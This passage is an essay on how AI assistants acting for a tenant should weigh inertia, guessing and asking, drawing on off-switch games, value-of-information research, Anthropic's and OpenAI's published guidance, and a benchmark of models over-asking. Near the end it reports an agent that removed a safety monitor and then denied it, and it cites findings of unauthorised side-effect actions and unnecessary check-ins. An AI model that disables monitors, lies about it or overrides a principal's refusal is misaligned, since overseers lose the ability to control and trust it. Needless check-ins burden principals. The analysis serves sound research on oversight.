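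An assistant that left things as they are only when an act was irreversible could go ahead. The tenant would risk only the loss from trying the change and going back, provided the assistant knew the size of that loss and the tenant really could go back. Of the remedies that let the assistant act on unranked options, this one gives up the least for a single large decision, and the tenant may learn what they prefer. The assistant would still need to limit the number of trials, because the tenant could lose a full point over ten of them.

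The rule would also have to count omissions as acts, because letting the deadline for a school place pass may be harder to reverse than signing a monthly lease.

### When waiting does the harm

In *Confidence as a Source of Deferral*, Hill (2018) describes keeping the status quo as a way of deferring to nature. Deferring in this way can leave the principal much worse off. Suppose the tenant has no home and is staying in a hotel while the assistant compares A and B. Each week in the hotel lowers the tenant's total by 0.1 points at every weight, so taking A today is better than taking A next week, and the same is true of B. The assistant should choose today unless it expects to learn something worth the wait.

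An assistant that compares results state by state can keep waiting when it plans to decide by tossing a coin. Today's toss might produce A and next week's might produce B, and the principal doesn't rank A today against B next week, so the assistant has no decisive reason to toss the coin today or on any later day. An assistant that compares expected scores stops waiting, because today's toss is worth 5.5 minus what the hotel has already cost, and next week's is worth 0.1 less than that.

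The assistant could instead have a time limit, and pick after three months without a unanimous improvement. But for a tenant settled in S, nothing about A has changed by then, so if the assistant had no good reason to move them in the first week, it still has none. The limit would remove the protection of inertia just so that the assistant does something, and a letting agent who knew the date could hold back better offers until it had passed.

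A time limit makes more sense when the status quo is getting worse. Suppose a pipe bursts in S while the tenant is on a flight. One plumber charges £150 and can come tomorrow, and another charges £300 and can come within the hour. Even if the assistant can't rank the two, calling either is better than letting the water run. The limit should depend on the damage, so the assistant can spend a few minutes looking for a plumber who is both cheap and quick, but not the whole afternoon.

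## When should the assistant ask instead?

A tenant on a flight can't choose between two plumbers, so the assistant has to. But most housing decisions leave time to ask. If the tenant has a preference that the assistant doesn't know, we can calculate the value of asking.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the tenant lives in S, A is the only other flat on the market, and the tenant has an exact weight w. The assistant thinks w is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. A's lead over S is 5w − 2, so it is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.5.

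If the assistant leaves the tenant in S, the tenant gains nothing. If it guesses that A is better and moves them, the average gain is the midpoint of that range, 0.5. If it asks, the tenant approves the move whenever w is above 0.4. That has a probability of three quarters, and the gain in those cases averages 0.75:

average gain from asking = 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5625

Asking therefore beats guessing by 0.0625 points. This matches the average loss from guessing wrong, since a guess is wrong a quarter of the time and a wrong guess loses the tenant 0.25 points on average. So the assistant should ask instead of guessing only if the question's burden on the tenant is less than 0.0625 points, which is under a third of A-plus's advantage over A. Compared with staying in S, though, asking is worthwhile for any burden up to 0.5625 points. An assistant that follows the inertia rule and never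 asks gives up the 0.5 points that guessing would have gained.

The value of asking depends heavily on which other flats are available. If B is on the market too, a guess still gains 0.5, but asking gains 1.0, because the tenant can say which of two very different flats suits them. Asking therefore adds 0.5 over guessing, eight times as much as before. If C is also available, the assistant should just take C. Asking would then add less than 0.01, because B is better than C only at weights below one third, and never by more than 0.2.

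*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) applies this method to assistants built on language models. The model estimates how likely each possible user intention is, simulates the answers to a question, and calculates how much better it could act after receiving them. It asks the most valuable question, and stops when no question is worth the burden on the user. The common alternative of asking whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold ignores the stakes. If every difference between the flats were ten times as large, the assistant would still be 75 percent confident that A suits the tenant better than S, but the question would be worth ten times as much. In 18 of 20 combinations of task and level of burden, the method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned rival.

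The assistant can't use the inertia rule to decide when to ask. At weights below 0.4, the tenant stays in S whether or not the assistant asks, so any question that takes time to answer fails the unanimity test. The assistant has to exempt questions from the rule, which seems harmless because a question doesn't commit the tenant to anything.

### When there is no weight to find

If the tenant has a gap between A and S, the assistant can't do this calculation. The calculation needs a probability that the tenant's exact weight lies in each part of the range, and this tenant has no exact weight. So there isn't a one in four chance that the weight is below 0.4. The gain of 0.5 from guessing depends on the same probabilities, so the assistant can't calculate that either.

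If the tenant answers "I can't say" and the assistant insists, the tenant may pick an option arbitrarily. If they name A half the time, acting on their answer gains an average of (5w − 2)/2 at weight w. This gain ranges from −0.25 to 0.75, so asking can't be ranked against leaving the tenant alone.

Giving the assistant a set of probabilities instead of one doesn't make the calculation work. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who has exact probabilities, updates them correctly and acts on them. Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that this guarantee can fail when probabilities are imprecise. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the same exception and describes a model by Isaac Levi in which inquiring into one's values means finding the relative weights of values that are already fixed. That model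 doesn't fit a tenant who has no weight to discover, only one who has yet to discover theirs.

The assistant still has a reason to ask, because a reply such as "you choose" would give it the authority to pick a flat. If it suspects that the tenant's preferences don't settle the choice, it should offer that reply alongside the names of the flats. Including it does little harm if the tenant is merely unsure which flat they prefer.

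### Assistance games

AI safety researchers use the same arithmetic to explain why a machine should let people overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants whatever is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, which is worth U to the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

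If the person always allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, waiting is never worse than the robot's other moves. Its advantage over the better of them is:

Δ = min( E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) )

For the tenant, U is A's lead over S. The two terms are 0.5625 and 0.0625, so Δ, the value of asking the question, is the smaller one, 0.0625. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem on free information.

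Neth discusses an example from Stuart Russell in which an assistant called Rob may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Her utility from the booking is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and proposing it to her first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, so that Rob is 90 percent sure she wants the hotel, the figures are 40 and 40.5. Rob still does better by asking, but almost any inconvenience from asking would outweigh the 0.5 gain.

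The result also depends on the person deciding well and the assistant hearing them correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a car driving a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. In Neth's version, a noisy channel may turn Alice's "yes" into a "no". Suppose the assistant gets the tenant's answer backwards with probability ε. Acting on what it hears then gains 0.5625 − 0.625ε on average. When ε is above 0.1, this is less than a guess gains, so the assistant would do better on average to move the tenant even when it hears "no".

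In the game, a refusal is only evidence of what the person wants, so an assistant that doubts the evidence enough can act despite the refusal. A tenant would not accept this, because the assistant needs the tenant's authority to give notice on S, and a "no" withholds it. If the assistant may have misheard, it should ask again.

### Certain assistants and fallible people

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) revise the game so that the assistant has to learn what the person wants. The person first sends a record of their choices. The assistant uses it to estimate the value of the status quo and of a new option, and then acts at once, does nothing or lets the person decide. The person may make mistakes when deciding, mostly when the two options are close in value.

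They prove that if the person makes no mistakes, handing the decision over is never worse than the other two moves. If the person makes mistakes and the assistant is certain of their preferences, handing it over is never the best move. For example, an assistant that is certain w is 0.5 expects to gain 0.5 by moving the tenant to A. If the tenant would mistakenly refuse one time in ten, it expects to gain only 0.45 by asking.

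The assistant may act without asking even when its estimate is wrong. If the tenant's weight is really 0.3, the assistant that treated 0.5 as certain moves them without asking and leaves them half a point worse off. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't build assistants that produce a single estimate of what a person wants with no measure of its uncertainty. In 1,000 simulated cases, each with a record of 30 choices, such an assistant never handed over a decision.

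One kind of assistant, if penalised for sending messages, won't hand a decision even to a person who makes no mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues therefore advise people who value their supervisory role not to penalise messages. This advice is in tension with the earlier calculation, which counted the tenant's time as a reason not to ask. One way to reconcile them is to count the tenant's time for small questions but not for questions about acts that need the tenant's consent.

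### How forced choices come to look like mistakes

So far the person in the game has had a complete ranking. Benavoli and colleagues then consider someone with two aims and no fixed way of trading them off. If made to choose, this person picks a weight, which varies from one occasion to the next.

Suppose the weight that a tenant of this kind gives to cheapness varies randomly from one choice to the next, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so that it usually falls between 0.3 and 0.7. The tenant chooses A over S whenever the weight is above 0.4, which happens about 84 percent of the time.

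| Forced choice | How often the tenant takes the one named first |
|---|---|
| C or S | Always |
| A-plus or A | Always |
| A or S | 84% |
| A-plus or B | 58% |
| A or B | 50% |

An assistant that assumes a single exact weight will treat the 16 percent of cases in which the tenant takes S as errors, although none of those choices goes against the tenant's own preferences. If the assistant is also certain of its estimate, the earlier result applies, and it stops leaving decisions to the tenant because it wrongly considers them erratic.

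The proof matters beyond housing because developers often train language models on forced comparisons. Many comparisons involve no trade-off, and the first two rows of the table show that forcing a choice does no harm in those cases. Benavoli and colleagues think forced comparisons make current alignment methods flawed from the start, which is therefore too strong as a general verdict.

The table also suggests how an assistant might detect a gap. Ordinary mistakes are most common when two options are close in value. If the tenant had an exact weight of 0.5 and made enough mistakes to choose S over A 16 percent of the time, they would also choose A over A-plus about a third of the time, because those two differ by only 0.2. A tenant with a gap never chooses A over A-plus, and their choices vary only when one flat is cheaper and the other is closer to work. Someone whose exact weight changes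 from day to day could produce the same pattern, so it doesn't prove that there is a gap.

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting the person say that two options are incomparable, and having the assistant keep a separate score for each aim. One option then counts as better only if it dominates the other. Their Proposition 5 shows that if the person makes no mistakes, neither acting at once nor doing nothing ever dominates handing the decision to the person. If the person does make mistakes and the assistant is certain, handing over the decision is worse whenever one option really is better.

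This gives the inertia rule less support than it might seem to. Benavoli and colleagues assume inertia instead of deriving it, because in their game a person who receives the decision keeps the status quo unless the new option is better. The result also doesn't need that assumption when the assistant knows the tenant's preferences. A tenant who tossed a coin between A and S would average 6.5 for cheapness and 4 for commute, and neither A (8 and 3) nor S (5 and 5) dominates that average.

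The proposition also doesn't require the assistant to hand over the choice. When the tenant has a gap between A and S, acting at once leads to A and handing over leads to S, and neither dominates the other. Benavoli and colleagues say that the robot then stays undecided and does nothing, which is inertia again, this time by the assistant. Nothing in the game shows why an undecided assistant should do nothing instead of picking.

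### Answers that the question shapes

People sometimes answer a question about their preferences without already having a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, review sixty years of evidence from surveys and experiments. Converse found in 1964 that, on some political issues, people who answered the same question months apart gave essentially random replies. People react differently to a 90 percent survival rate than to a 10 percent death rate. Offering "I don't know" as a reply changes the results dramatically, which suggests that many people answer just to be cooperative.

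Ghafouri and colleagues found related problems in the kind of ratings developers use to train language models. For 18.6 percent of prompts, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority view of whether something was harmful. They expect people to have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and weaker preferences or none when a question is unfamiliar or depends on values, so they don't infer that all such ratings are worthless.

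An assistant can use their tests. It might ask "Would you travel further to save £150 a month?" and, a week later, "Would you pay £150 a month more for a shorter journey?" A tenant who says yes to both has probably not settled the trade-off, and the assistant shouldn't treat the later answer as an instruction to give notice on S. Asking everything twice would be tiresome, so this is worth doing only for large decisions.

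Some people can't answer because they don't know enough about the options. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they were pretending to buy. Participants could answer, or ask for examples or an explanation first. All of them needed help with at least one feature. They stated a preference in 85 percent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 percent after an explanation.

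So if the tenant says "I don't know" about A and S, the assistant shouldn't immediately conclude that the tenant has a gap. It could send photographs, or suggest trying the journey from A one morning. When Saracay and colleagues tested five language models with simulated shoppers of this kind, none led the shopper to the right item more than 56 percent of the time. One model scored 94.3 percent when it had the shopper's full preferences from the start, but 27.6 percent when it had to help the shopper form them over five turns.

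It is less clear that the models failed to help people construct preferences, as the paper's title puts it. Each simulated shopper has an item in mind from the beginning and the conversation only uncovers its features, so the shopper's problem is ignorance. In the sweater study, a participant who wrote something down after seeing examples may have discovered a preference, formed one or just picked something.

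A newly formed preference can still settle the choice, as long as the tenant forms it. If a morning on the train persuades them that they want a shorter commute, the assistant should act on that. But the assistant's choice of what to show can affect the answer, since photographs of A's garden may lead to a different one than a map of the bus route. Neth notes that Rob's proposal might itself change Alice's preferences, and that an assistant could have an incentive to make a person's preferences easier to satisfy. The assistant can reduce this risk by describing each flat's drawbacks as well as its strengths. However well it phrases the question, the assistant also can't make the tenant's commitment, in Chang's sense, for them.

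### The burden on the principal

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) observes that an assistant that is too uncertain hands over so many decisions that it is no longer useful. Developers may even gain from this. Benavoli and colleagues describe a "corporate" strategy, in which the assistant proposes whatever the person is most likely to accept rather than what would help most. This produces many messages, so a company that charges by use profits.

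Sometimes it is better to act and let the principal object. Let c be the burden on the tenant of answering a question, and k the burden of undoing a wrong choice. The assistant's guess about A is wrong a quarter of the time, so acting first imposes an average burden of at most k/4, and is better than asking if k is less than 4c. This favours acting first on a grocery order that the tenant can edit until the evening, but asking before giving notice on S, since the tenant may not be able to get the flat back.

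Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues built an assistant that makes this comparison (*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, 2026). In a test of household planning with simulated users, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of their preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. When users could easily correct an answer afterwards, the assistant calculated that asking first often had no advantage.

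The tenant may also have other assistants competing for their attention. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model one person who checks in from time to time and answers one question at a time from several agents. Each agent can search old records, ask, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer, and can withdraw its question if a search succeeds. They prove that no rule that ranks the questions by assessing each task separately is always best. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because the person can reply while it works. Their method, which considers tasks in pairs, cut costs by 18 to 31 percent on average compared with three standard rules.

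In this model, each failed search makes it less likely that the next will succeed. Suppose there is an even chance that the tenant's old messages contain the answer, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 25 percent chance of success. After one failure the chance falls to 17 percent, and after two it falls to 10 percent, so the assistant should soon stop looking and ask. But Wang and colleagues assume that the person always has the right answer. If the tenant's preferences don't settle the choice, both searching and asking will fail, and the assistant needs some other way to decide when to stop.

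### When the principal is away

If the assistant can't reach the tenant, it has to work from the guidance it already has. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well an AI agent could predict people's choices from such guidance. In their experiment, 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They then made 13 similar choices themselves, which the agent tried to predict.

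| What the agent had | Choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |

People's written instructions raised the agent's accuracy by only six percentage points over what it could predict without knowing anything about the person. Two of the person's earlier choices helped as much, as long as those choices weren't too easy. The problem was mostly how people wrote the instructions, because accuracy rose to 73 percent when an AI model wrote them from a person's earlier choices. People were also poor judges of which kind of guidance worked better for them. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56 percent gave the agent the better kind, which is not reliably more than chance.

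These figures slightly overstate how well guessing works. Participants had to choose a lottery every time, so some of their choices may have been picks, and predicting a pick doesn't satisfy a preference. Most of the accuracy also came from knowing what people in general choose. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2026) finds a similar weakness in household agents, which fill in unstated details from general assumptions instead of evidence about the person they serve. Having the agent state the preference it has inferred before it acts recovers much of the loss, and would also let a tenant correct the inference.

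The assistant can avoid some questions by looking at the tenant's past choices. Suppose the tenant once chose between two flats just like A and B. If they took the one like A, their weight is above 0.5, so A beats S for certain and the assistant doesn't need to ask. If they took the one like B, their weight is between 0.3 and 0.5. Guessing is then worth nothing on average, and asking is worth 0.125, twice as much as before. By looking first, the assistant asks half as often and the tenant ends up in the same flat. This works only if the earlier choice expressed a preference and wasn't an arbitrary pick.

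The assistant may ask and get no reply. Suppose asking has no drawbacks and the tenant answers before the deadline with probability r. If the assistant keeps the tenant in S when no reply comes, the average gain is 0.5625r. This beats the 0.5 from guessing without asking only if r is above eight ninths. Asking first and guessing if there is no reply gains 0.5 + 0.0625r, which is better than either.

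So when the assistant doesn't know what weight the tenant uses, the tenant stands to lose a lot if it leaves things as they are by default. But the figures assume that every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 is equally likely, which the assistant may have no grounds for, and they don't apply if the tenant's preferences don't settle the choice. An unanswered message doesn't authorise a move either.

The assistant can avoid much of this by asking one question when it takes the job, "If I can't reach you, should I use my judgement or leave things as they are?" The answer covers many later choices, and the tenant can give different answers for groceries and leases. *AM-Bench* (2026) similarly advises people to specify, before delegating, which changes need their approval. The assistant should be the one to ask, because people differ in how well they brief an agent. In *Agentic Interactions*, an experiment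 in which AI agents negotiated for buyers and sellers, the outcome often depended more on who had written an agent's instructions than on the information the agents shared.

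## What are today's assistants told to do, and what do they do?

Most principals never say what an assistant should do when it can't reach them. The assistant then acts on dispositions it acquired in training, which its developer has tried to shape. Anthropic has published a long constitution describing the behaviour it wants from its model, Claude, and OpenAI has published a long Model Spec for its GPT models. Both companies want a model that works out what people mean, asks about some choices, and takes particular care over acts with serious consequences, rather than one that simply leaves things as they are.

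### What Anthropic asks of Claude

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules. They think rules make most sense when mistakes would be very costly, when a model's judgement may be unreliable, or when other people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. A fixed rule such as the inertia rule seems to suit a tenancy, because the tenant may not be able to get S back and a letting agent who has learned how the assistant breaks ties can exploit that. Neither risk matters much with a grocery order. So Anthropic's approach leaves room for the inertia rule with leases, though not in every case.

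Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to look for the most plausible reading of a request, taking it neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who wants help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new content. Acting on the most plausible reading is a form of guessing. If the assistant thought 0.5 was the most likely weight, it would move the tenant to A, whereas inertia would keep them in S. But Askell and Carlsmith also warn Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tell it to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

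This advice works better when the assistant doesn't know the principal's preferences than when those preferences have a gap. A request is ambiguous if the principal could have meant more than one thing. A tenant whose preferences don't rank flats A and S may have said exactly what they meant, and no interpretation of their words would rank the two. The assistant then needs the tenant's authority to choose rather than clarification.

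In some of the constitution's examples, Claude leaves alone what the user hasn't asked it to change, which looks like inertia. A user who wants one bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. It should also avoid switching to a different programming language. This can be more restrained than the inertia rule, which permits any change that is better on every admissible reading. The rule would usually permit fixing a second bug. By the same reasoning, an assistant whose only job is to book a removal van should mention any cheaper home insurance it finds, but not change the policy.

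Anthropic's guidance differs most from the inertia rule on the value of doing nothing. Askell and Carlsmith write that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe, and that failing to help usually has a downside, though sometimes one worth accepting. They also warn against needless check-ins. Under the inertia rule, staying in S needs no justification. An assistant that applied the rule with ten criteria and no limits on the weights would approve about one change in a thousand, which is the sort of caution they object to. Their objection is weaker when the only options are S and A, because moving a tenant to a flat they don't prefer doesn't help them much. It is stronger when an assistant turns down A and then never looks for C.

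One passage tells Claude to comply if Anthropic wants it to pause or stop what it is doing, because this "null action" rarely does harm and the power to stop a model is an important safeguard. The passage concerns an order to stop, not what Claude should do when it has no orders. Stopping can still do harm, for example if Claude stops after giving notice on S and before signing for C.

The constitution also calls for a strong prior towards expected behaviour and for caution about drastic or irreversible actions. Expected behaviour is also a baseline, and it often differs from doing nothing. A tenant who has handed their renewals to an assistant expects it to renew the lease, so this prior comes close to treating the tenant's standing plan as the status quo. The caution about irreversible actions resembles the milder form of inertia, under which an assistant leaves things alone only when it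 couldn't reverse the change.

Claude should be warier of an instruction that unlocks behaviour outside its defaults than of one that makes it more conservative. If a message of doubtful origin tells it not to swear, it can obey, since it would do so if any user asked. A doubtful message telling the assistant to keep the tenant in S likewise needs less checking than one telling it to give notice. But an instruction that sounds cautious can still do harm. If the lease ended on Friday, the tenant would lose their home if the assistant obeyed "Don't sign anything this week".

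It can also be unclear whose wishes count. Claude has three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the companies that build products on Claude (operators), and users. An operator can change or restrict Claude's defaults, and Claude should generally follow a restriction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it. A housing company that ran the tenant's assistant could therefore tell it never to end a contract without written confirmation, a kind of inertia the tenant might welcome. An instruction to break ties in favour of the company's own flats is much more doubtful. Askell and Carlsmith hold that users have some entitlements that operators can't override, but they leave Claude to judge many such cases.

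Claude may also have nobody to ask. Operators often aren't following the conversation, and some automated systems have no human user. One copy of Claude can direct other copies, acting as their operator or user. If a copy comparing flats for a tenant asks the directing copy for guidance, the directing copy may not know any more about the tenant.

### What OpenAI asks of GPT

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Its broad aim is still to make models useful, safe and "aligned with the needs of users and developers" (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models that take more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Constantin (2026) writes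 in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should grasp what people want instead of following their words literally.

The rule closest to inertia concerns side effects. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese comparison of the new Model Spec with the August version, GPT needs explicit and specific permission for two kinds of side effect: a large burden on the user beyond what the request naturally implies, and an effect on other people beyond what social norms allow. An assistant that gave notice on S when the tenant had only asked it to watch the listings would break this rule.

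The rule resembles the argument from authority more than Bewley's, because it depends on whether the tenant has permitted the act, not on whether the act is an improvement. A tenant who explicitly tells the assistant to take A has given permission, even if A and S are unranked. If the tenant never asked the assistant to arrange a move, it may need permission to move them to C, even though C is better at every weight. Small side effects don't need permission, so the rule avoids the main practical fault of inertia, which is that trivial losses can block a change.

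OpenAI also moved the Spec's rule on side effects from root level, where nothing in a conversation can override it, to user level, where an explicit instruction from the user can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets this, although the answer he got from an AI model was that the change made no practical difference. The new level seems right for burdens on the user. The protection exists for the tenant's sake, and a tenant who says "just sort it out, whatever it takes" should be able to give it up. It is harder to see why the tenant should be able to give up a flatmate's protection, though OpenAI's separate rules against harm would still apply.

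The Spec's treatment of ambiguity has something in common with unanimity. According to Mowshowitz, under the Spec GPT should cover every reading of an ambiguous request if it can, and otherwise ask or offer a safer alternative. Covering every reading is easy when the output is text. If the tenant wants flats "near the station" and the town has two stations, the assistant can send a list for each. When it can take only one action, such as signing a single lease, it can cover both readings only if one option suits both, such as a flat halfway between the stations.

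OpenAI doesn't want a model to follow instructions only literally, because that fails in cases nobody foresaw, or to decide privately what someone really wants, because that puts the model's judgement in place of theirs. GPT may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not act as though the user had already made a decision that it only expects them to make later. This counts against filling a gap by guessing. Even if an assistant could predict that the tenant would come to prefer A after a month's thought, it can't give notice based on a decision the tenant hasn't made yet.

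In one of the Spec's examples, which 日本時事新聞 describes, a user once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse. Now they ask it to order a chocolate lava cake. GPT should ask whether the user means this as an exception or would rather wait a little before deciding. Ordering the cake straight away would ignore the earlier request, and refusing outright would give that request too much weight.

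An assistant that followed inertia would not order the cake, whether it took the present state or the earlier request as the baseline. OpenAI's advice differs slightly, because it counts a flat refusal as a mistake, but it also wouldn't have the assistant order a cake while the question is open. The example also isn't a gap, because the user has expressed two wishes at different times and can probably say which one matters more tonight. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A harder example would have a user who replies "I can't say", or who is on a plane when the order has to be placed.

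### Memory and standing arrangements

OpenAI's new guidance on memory affects how often a user's preferences will seem not to settle a choice. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German account of these changes, reports that GPT should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. GPT should also separate what the user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference should never override an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank.

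Suppose the tenant once chose a cheap, remote room for a month. An assistant that treated this as a lasting preference might drop the lower weights from its range and conclude that A is better than S. Under OpenAI's guidance it should leave the range as it was, so A and S stay unranked. This leaves more choices unsettled, so an assistant that keeps the status quo whenever it can't rank the options would act less often. But OpenAI also doesn't want users to have to repeat themselves. 日本時事新聞 reports that GPT should carry over preferences and corrections from earlier conversations, so someone who rejects three ground-floor flats for the same reason shouldn't have to reject a fourth.

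When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, GPT should state its assumption or ask, instead of quietly deciding. KIberblick gives the example of an agent that pays a user's bills automatically but asks before paying if the bank details have changed. The agent's baseline is the user's standing arrangement, not inaction, since it pays every month without asking. It asks when something suggests that the arrangement may no longer be what the user thought it was. An assistant could similarly renew the tenant's lease on the same terms, but ask if the landlord had added a clause or raised the rent.

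An assistant that writes "I've booked the later train because you usually avoid early starts" has stated an assumption instead of asking. It has already acted, and relies on the tenant to object. That is reasonable for a ticket the tenant can change. Before signing a lease, the assistant would need to state its assumption and allow time for a reply, which amounts to asking.

The Spec also advises GPT to briefly explain the important trade-offs between several reasonable options if there is reason to think the user would want to compare them, and to mention trade-offs of cost, speed and quality as needed. This suits the choice between A and S, since two lines are enough to show the tenant what each flat offers. The assistant must still judge which trade-offs are worth the user's attention, and most of the trade-offs in a weekly shop are not worth mentioning.

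Like Anthropic, OpenAI wants people to be able to stop its models. A new root-level principle requires GPT to cooperate with people who have the authority to monitor, correct or shut it down, and to obey an instruction to pause or abandon a task. GPT can object through proper channels, but it can't put its own judgement first, even when it is confident. Giving special weight to an order to stop is different from giving it to the status quo, because stopping can itself change things. If the tenant's lease has to be renewed today, an assistant that stops before renewing it changes where they live.

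OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin notes that, a week before the new version appeared, the company reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. What developers want their assistants to do therefore does not necessarily show how the assistants behave.

### Asking when they could have acted

Li and colleagues tested whether models know when a missing preference matters. Their tasks, which involved allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing an apartment for a group and matching people in pairs, came with four possible responses. A model could act, ask about a preference, ask about the group's objective, or propose relaxing a requirement. For missing preferences, the test for acting was:

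acceptable actions = the actions accepted under completion 1 ∩ those accepted under completion 2

The model should act if some action is acceptable under every completion. It should ask if no single action is, but each completion has an acceptable action of its own. The same test applies when the group's objective is uncertain, with the possible objectives in place of the completions. If no action meets the requirements at all, the model should propose the smallest permitted change to them.

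The 4,320 tasks came in pairs. Both tasks in a pair lacked the same kind of information or had the same kind of requirement, but the model had enough to act on in only one of them. A model that asked whenever it noticed something missing would therefore fail half of the preference tasks and every preference pair. Computer programs worked out the right answers, so no other AI model had to judge the results.

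The four models were GPT-6-Astra, Claude-5-Sonnet, Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-6-Astra made the right kind of decision in 92.57 percent of tasks. Of its 321 errors, 303 came in tasks where it should simply have acted. Claude-5-Sonnet made 551 errors, 468 of them in such tasks. Because exactly half of the tasks called for action, these counts translate into error rates:

| Model | Errors when it should have acted | Errors when it should have asked or proposed a change |
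|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 14.0% (303 of 2,160) | 0.8% (18 of 2,160) |
| Claude-5-Sonnet | 21.7% (468 of 2,160) | 3.8% (83 of 2,160) |

Both models rarely failed to ask a necessary question, but they often checked in when they could have acted, which Anthropic warns Claude against. They did better at choosing apartments and scheduling meetings than at the other two kinds of task, which is mildly encouraging for an assistant that manages someone's housing.

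The burden on a principal depends on how often a question is necessary. Suppose that GPT-6-Astra's error rates carried over to ordinary delegation and that nine choices in ten had an option acceptable on every reading. Out of 100 choices, it would raise about 10 necessary questions and 13 unnecessary ones. In the test, where half the tasks called for a question or a change, only about one in eight of its questions would have been unnecessary. A tenant who finds most of the questions pointless may start approving everything unread, and such approval is poor evidence that they want to leave S.

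### How the wording changes the decision

The models also decided correctly more often when the researchers told them more precisely what a response should contain. In a separate comparison of 540 pairs, Li and colleagues removed some superficial clues to the right answer. They then gave the models each task twice, in fresh conversations, once with the original wording and once with an exact list of the required fields. GPT-6-Astra got both decisions right in 76.67 percent of pairs with the original wording and 98.33 percent with the list. Claude-5-Sonnet and Gemini-3.1-Pro also improved.

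The extra wording contained no information about anyone's preferences. Unreadable answers don't explain the change in GPT-6-Astra's results either, because all its answers were already in a format the computer could read. Perhaps having to name the action or the missing comparison made the model check whether there was one. Whatever the reason, the 14 percent figure is not a fixed trait of the model, and a developer who rewrites a form could unintentionally change how often an assistant asks its principal.

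A response could contain the right decision and still be unusable. Only 50.79 percent of GPT-6-Astra's responses in the main test passed every check. The model correctly recognised all 720 cases in which the group had to relax a requirement, but all 720 responses failed because they did not put the resulting action in the required place. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the test's original wording did not always make that place clear, so the test itself caused much of this failure.

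For an assistant, though, deciding to ask is different from asking well. Suppose it rightly sees that it can't choose between A and S without the tenant, and then asks, "Do you like cheap flats?" The tenant says yes, which doesn't help the assistant choose. It needed to ask whether the lower rent (three points) is worth the longer journey (two points).

In a further experiment, the models received an answer to their question or proposed change and then had to finish the task. GPT-6-Astra completed 99.07 percent of 540 such tasks, compared with 99.81 percent when it received the missing information without having to ask. Claude-5-Sonnet, which had asked unnecessarily in the main test, failed more often, and many of its failures came from naming a final action before it had received the answer. The results for Gemini-3.1-Pro are weak evidence of its judgement, because the checking program rejected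 501 of its 540 first responses for their formatting.

Other experiments have found assistants doing too much. *Task Success Is Not Enough* found that unauthorised actions with side effects became far more common when a task had a built-in ambiguity. The difference from Li and colleagues' results may come from the setting. Their models were given a puzzle that listed asking among the answers, and choosing to act had no real-world effect. An agent working through someone's email or calendar has a task and the tools to finish it, but no list of options that includes stopping. Different models and scoring methods could also explain the difference, so these results don't justify calling today's assistants too timid or too bold in general.

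### How the test differs from inertia

This test sets a stricter condition for acting than the inertia rule does when only the best actions count as acceptable. Suppose the tenant lives in S, and B and C are available. Neither B nor C is the best flat on every reading, so the test would require the assistant to ask. The inertia rule lets the assistant move the tenant to C at once, and asking first would gain the tenant almost nothing. The test would still count the move as an error because its condition doesn't depend on how much is at stake.

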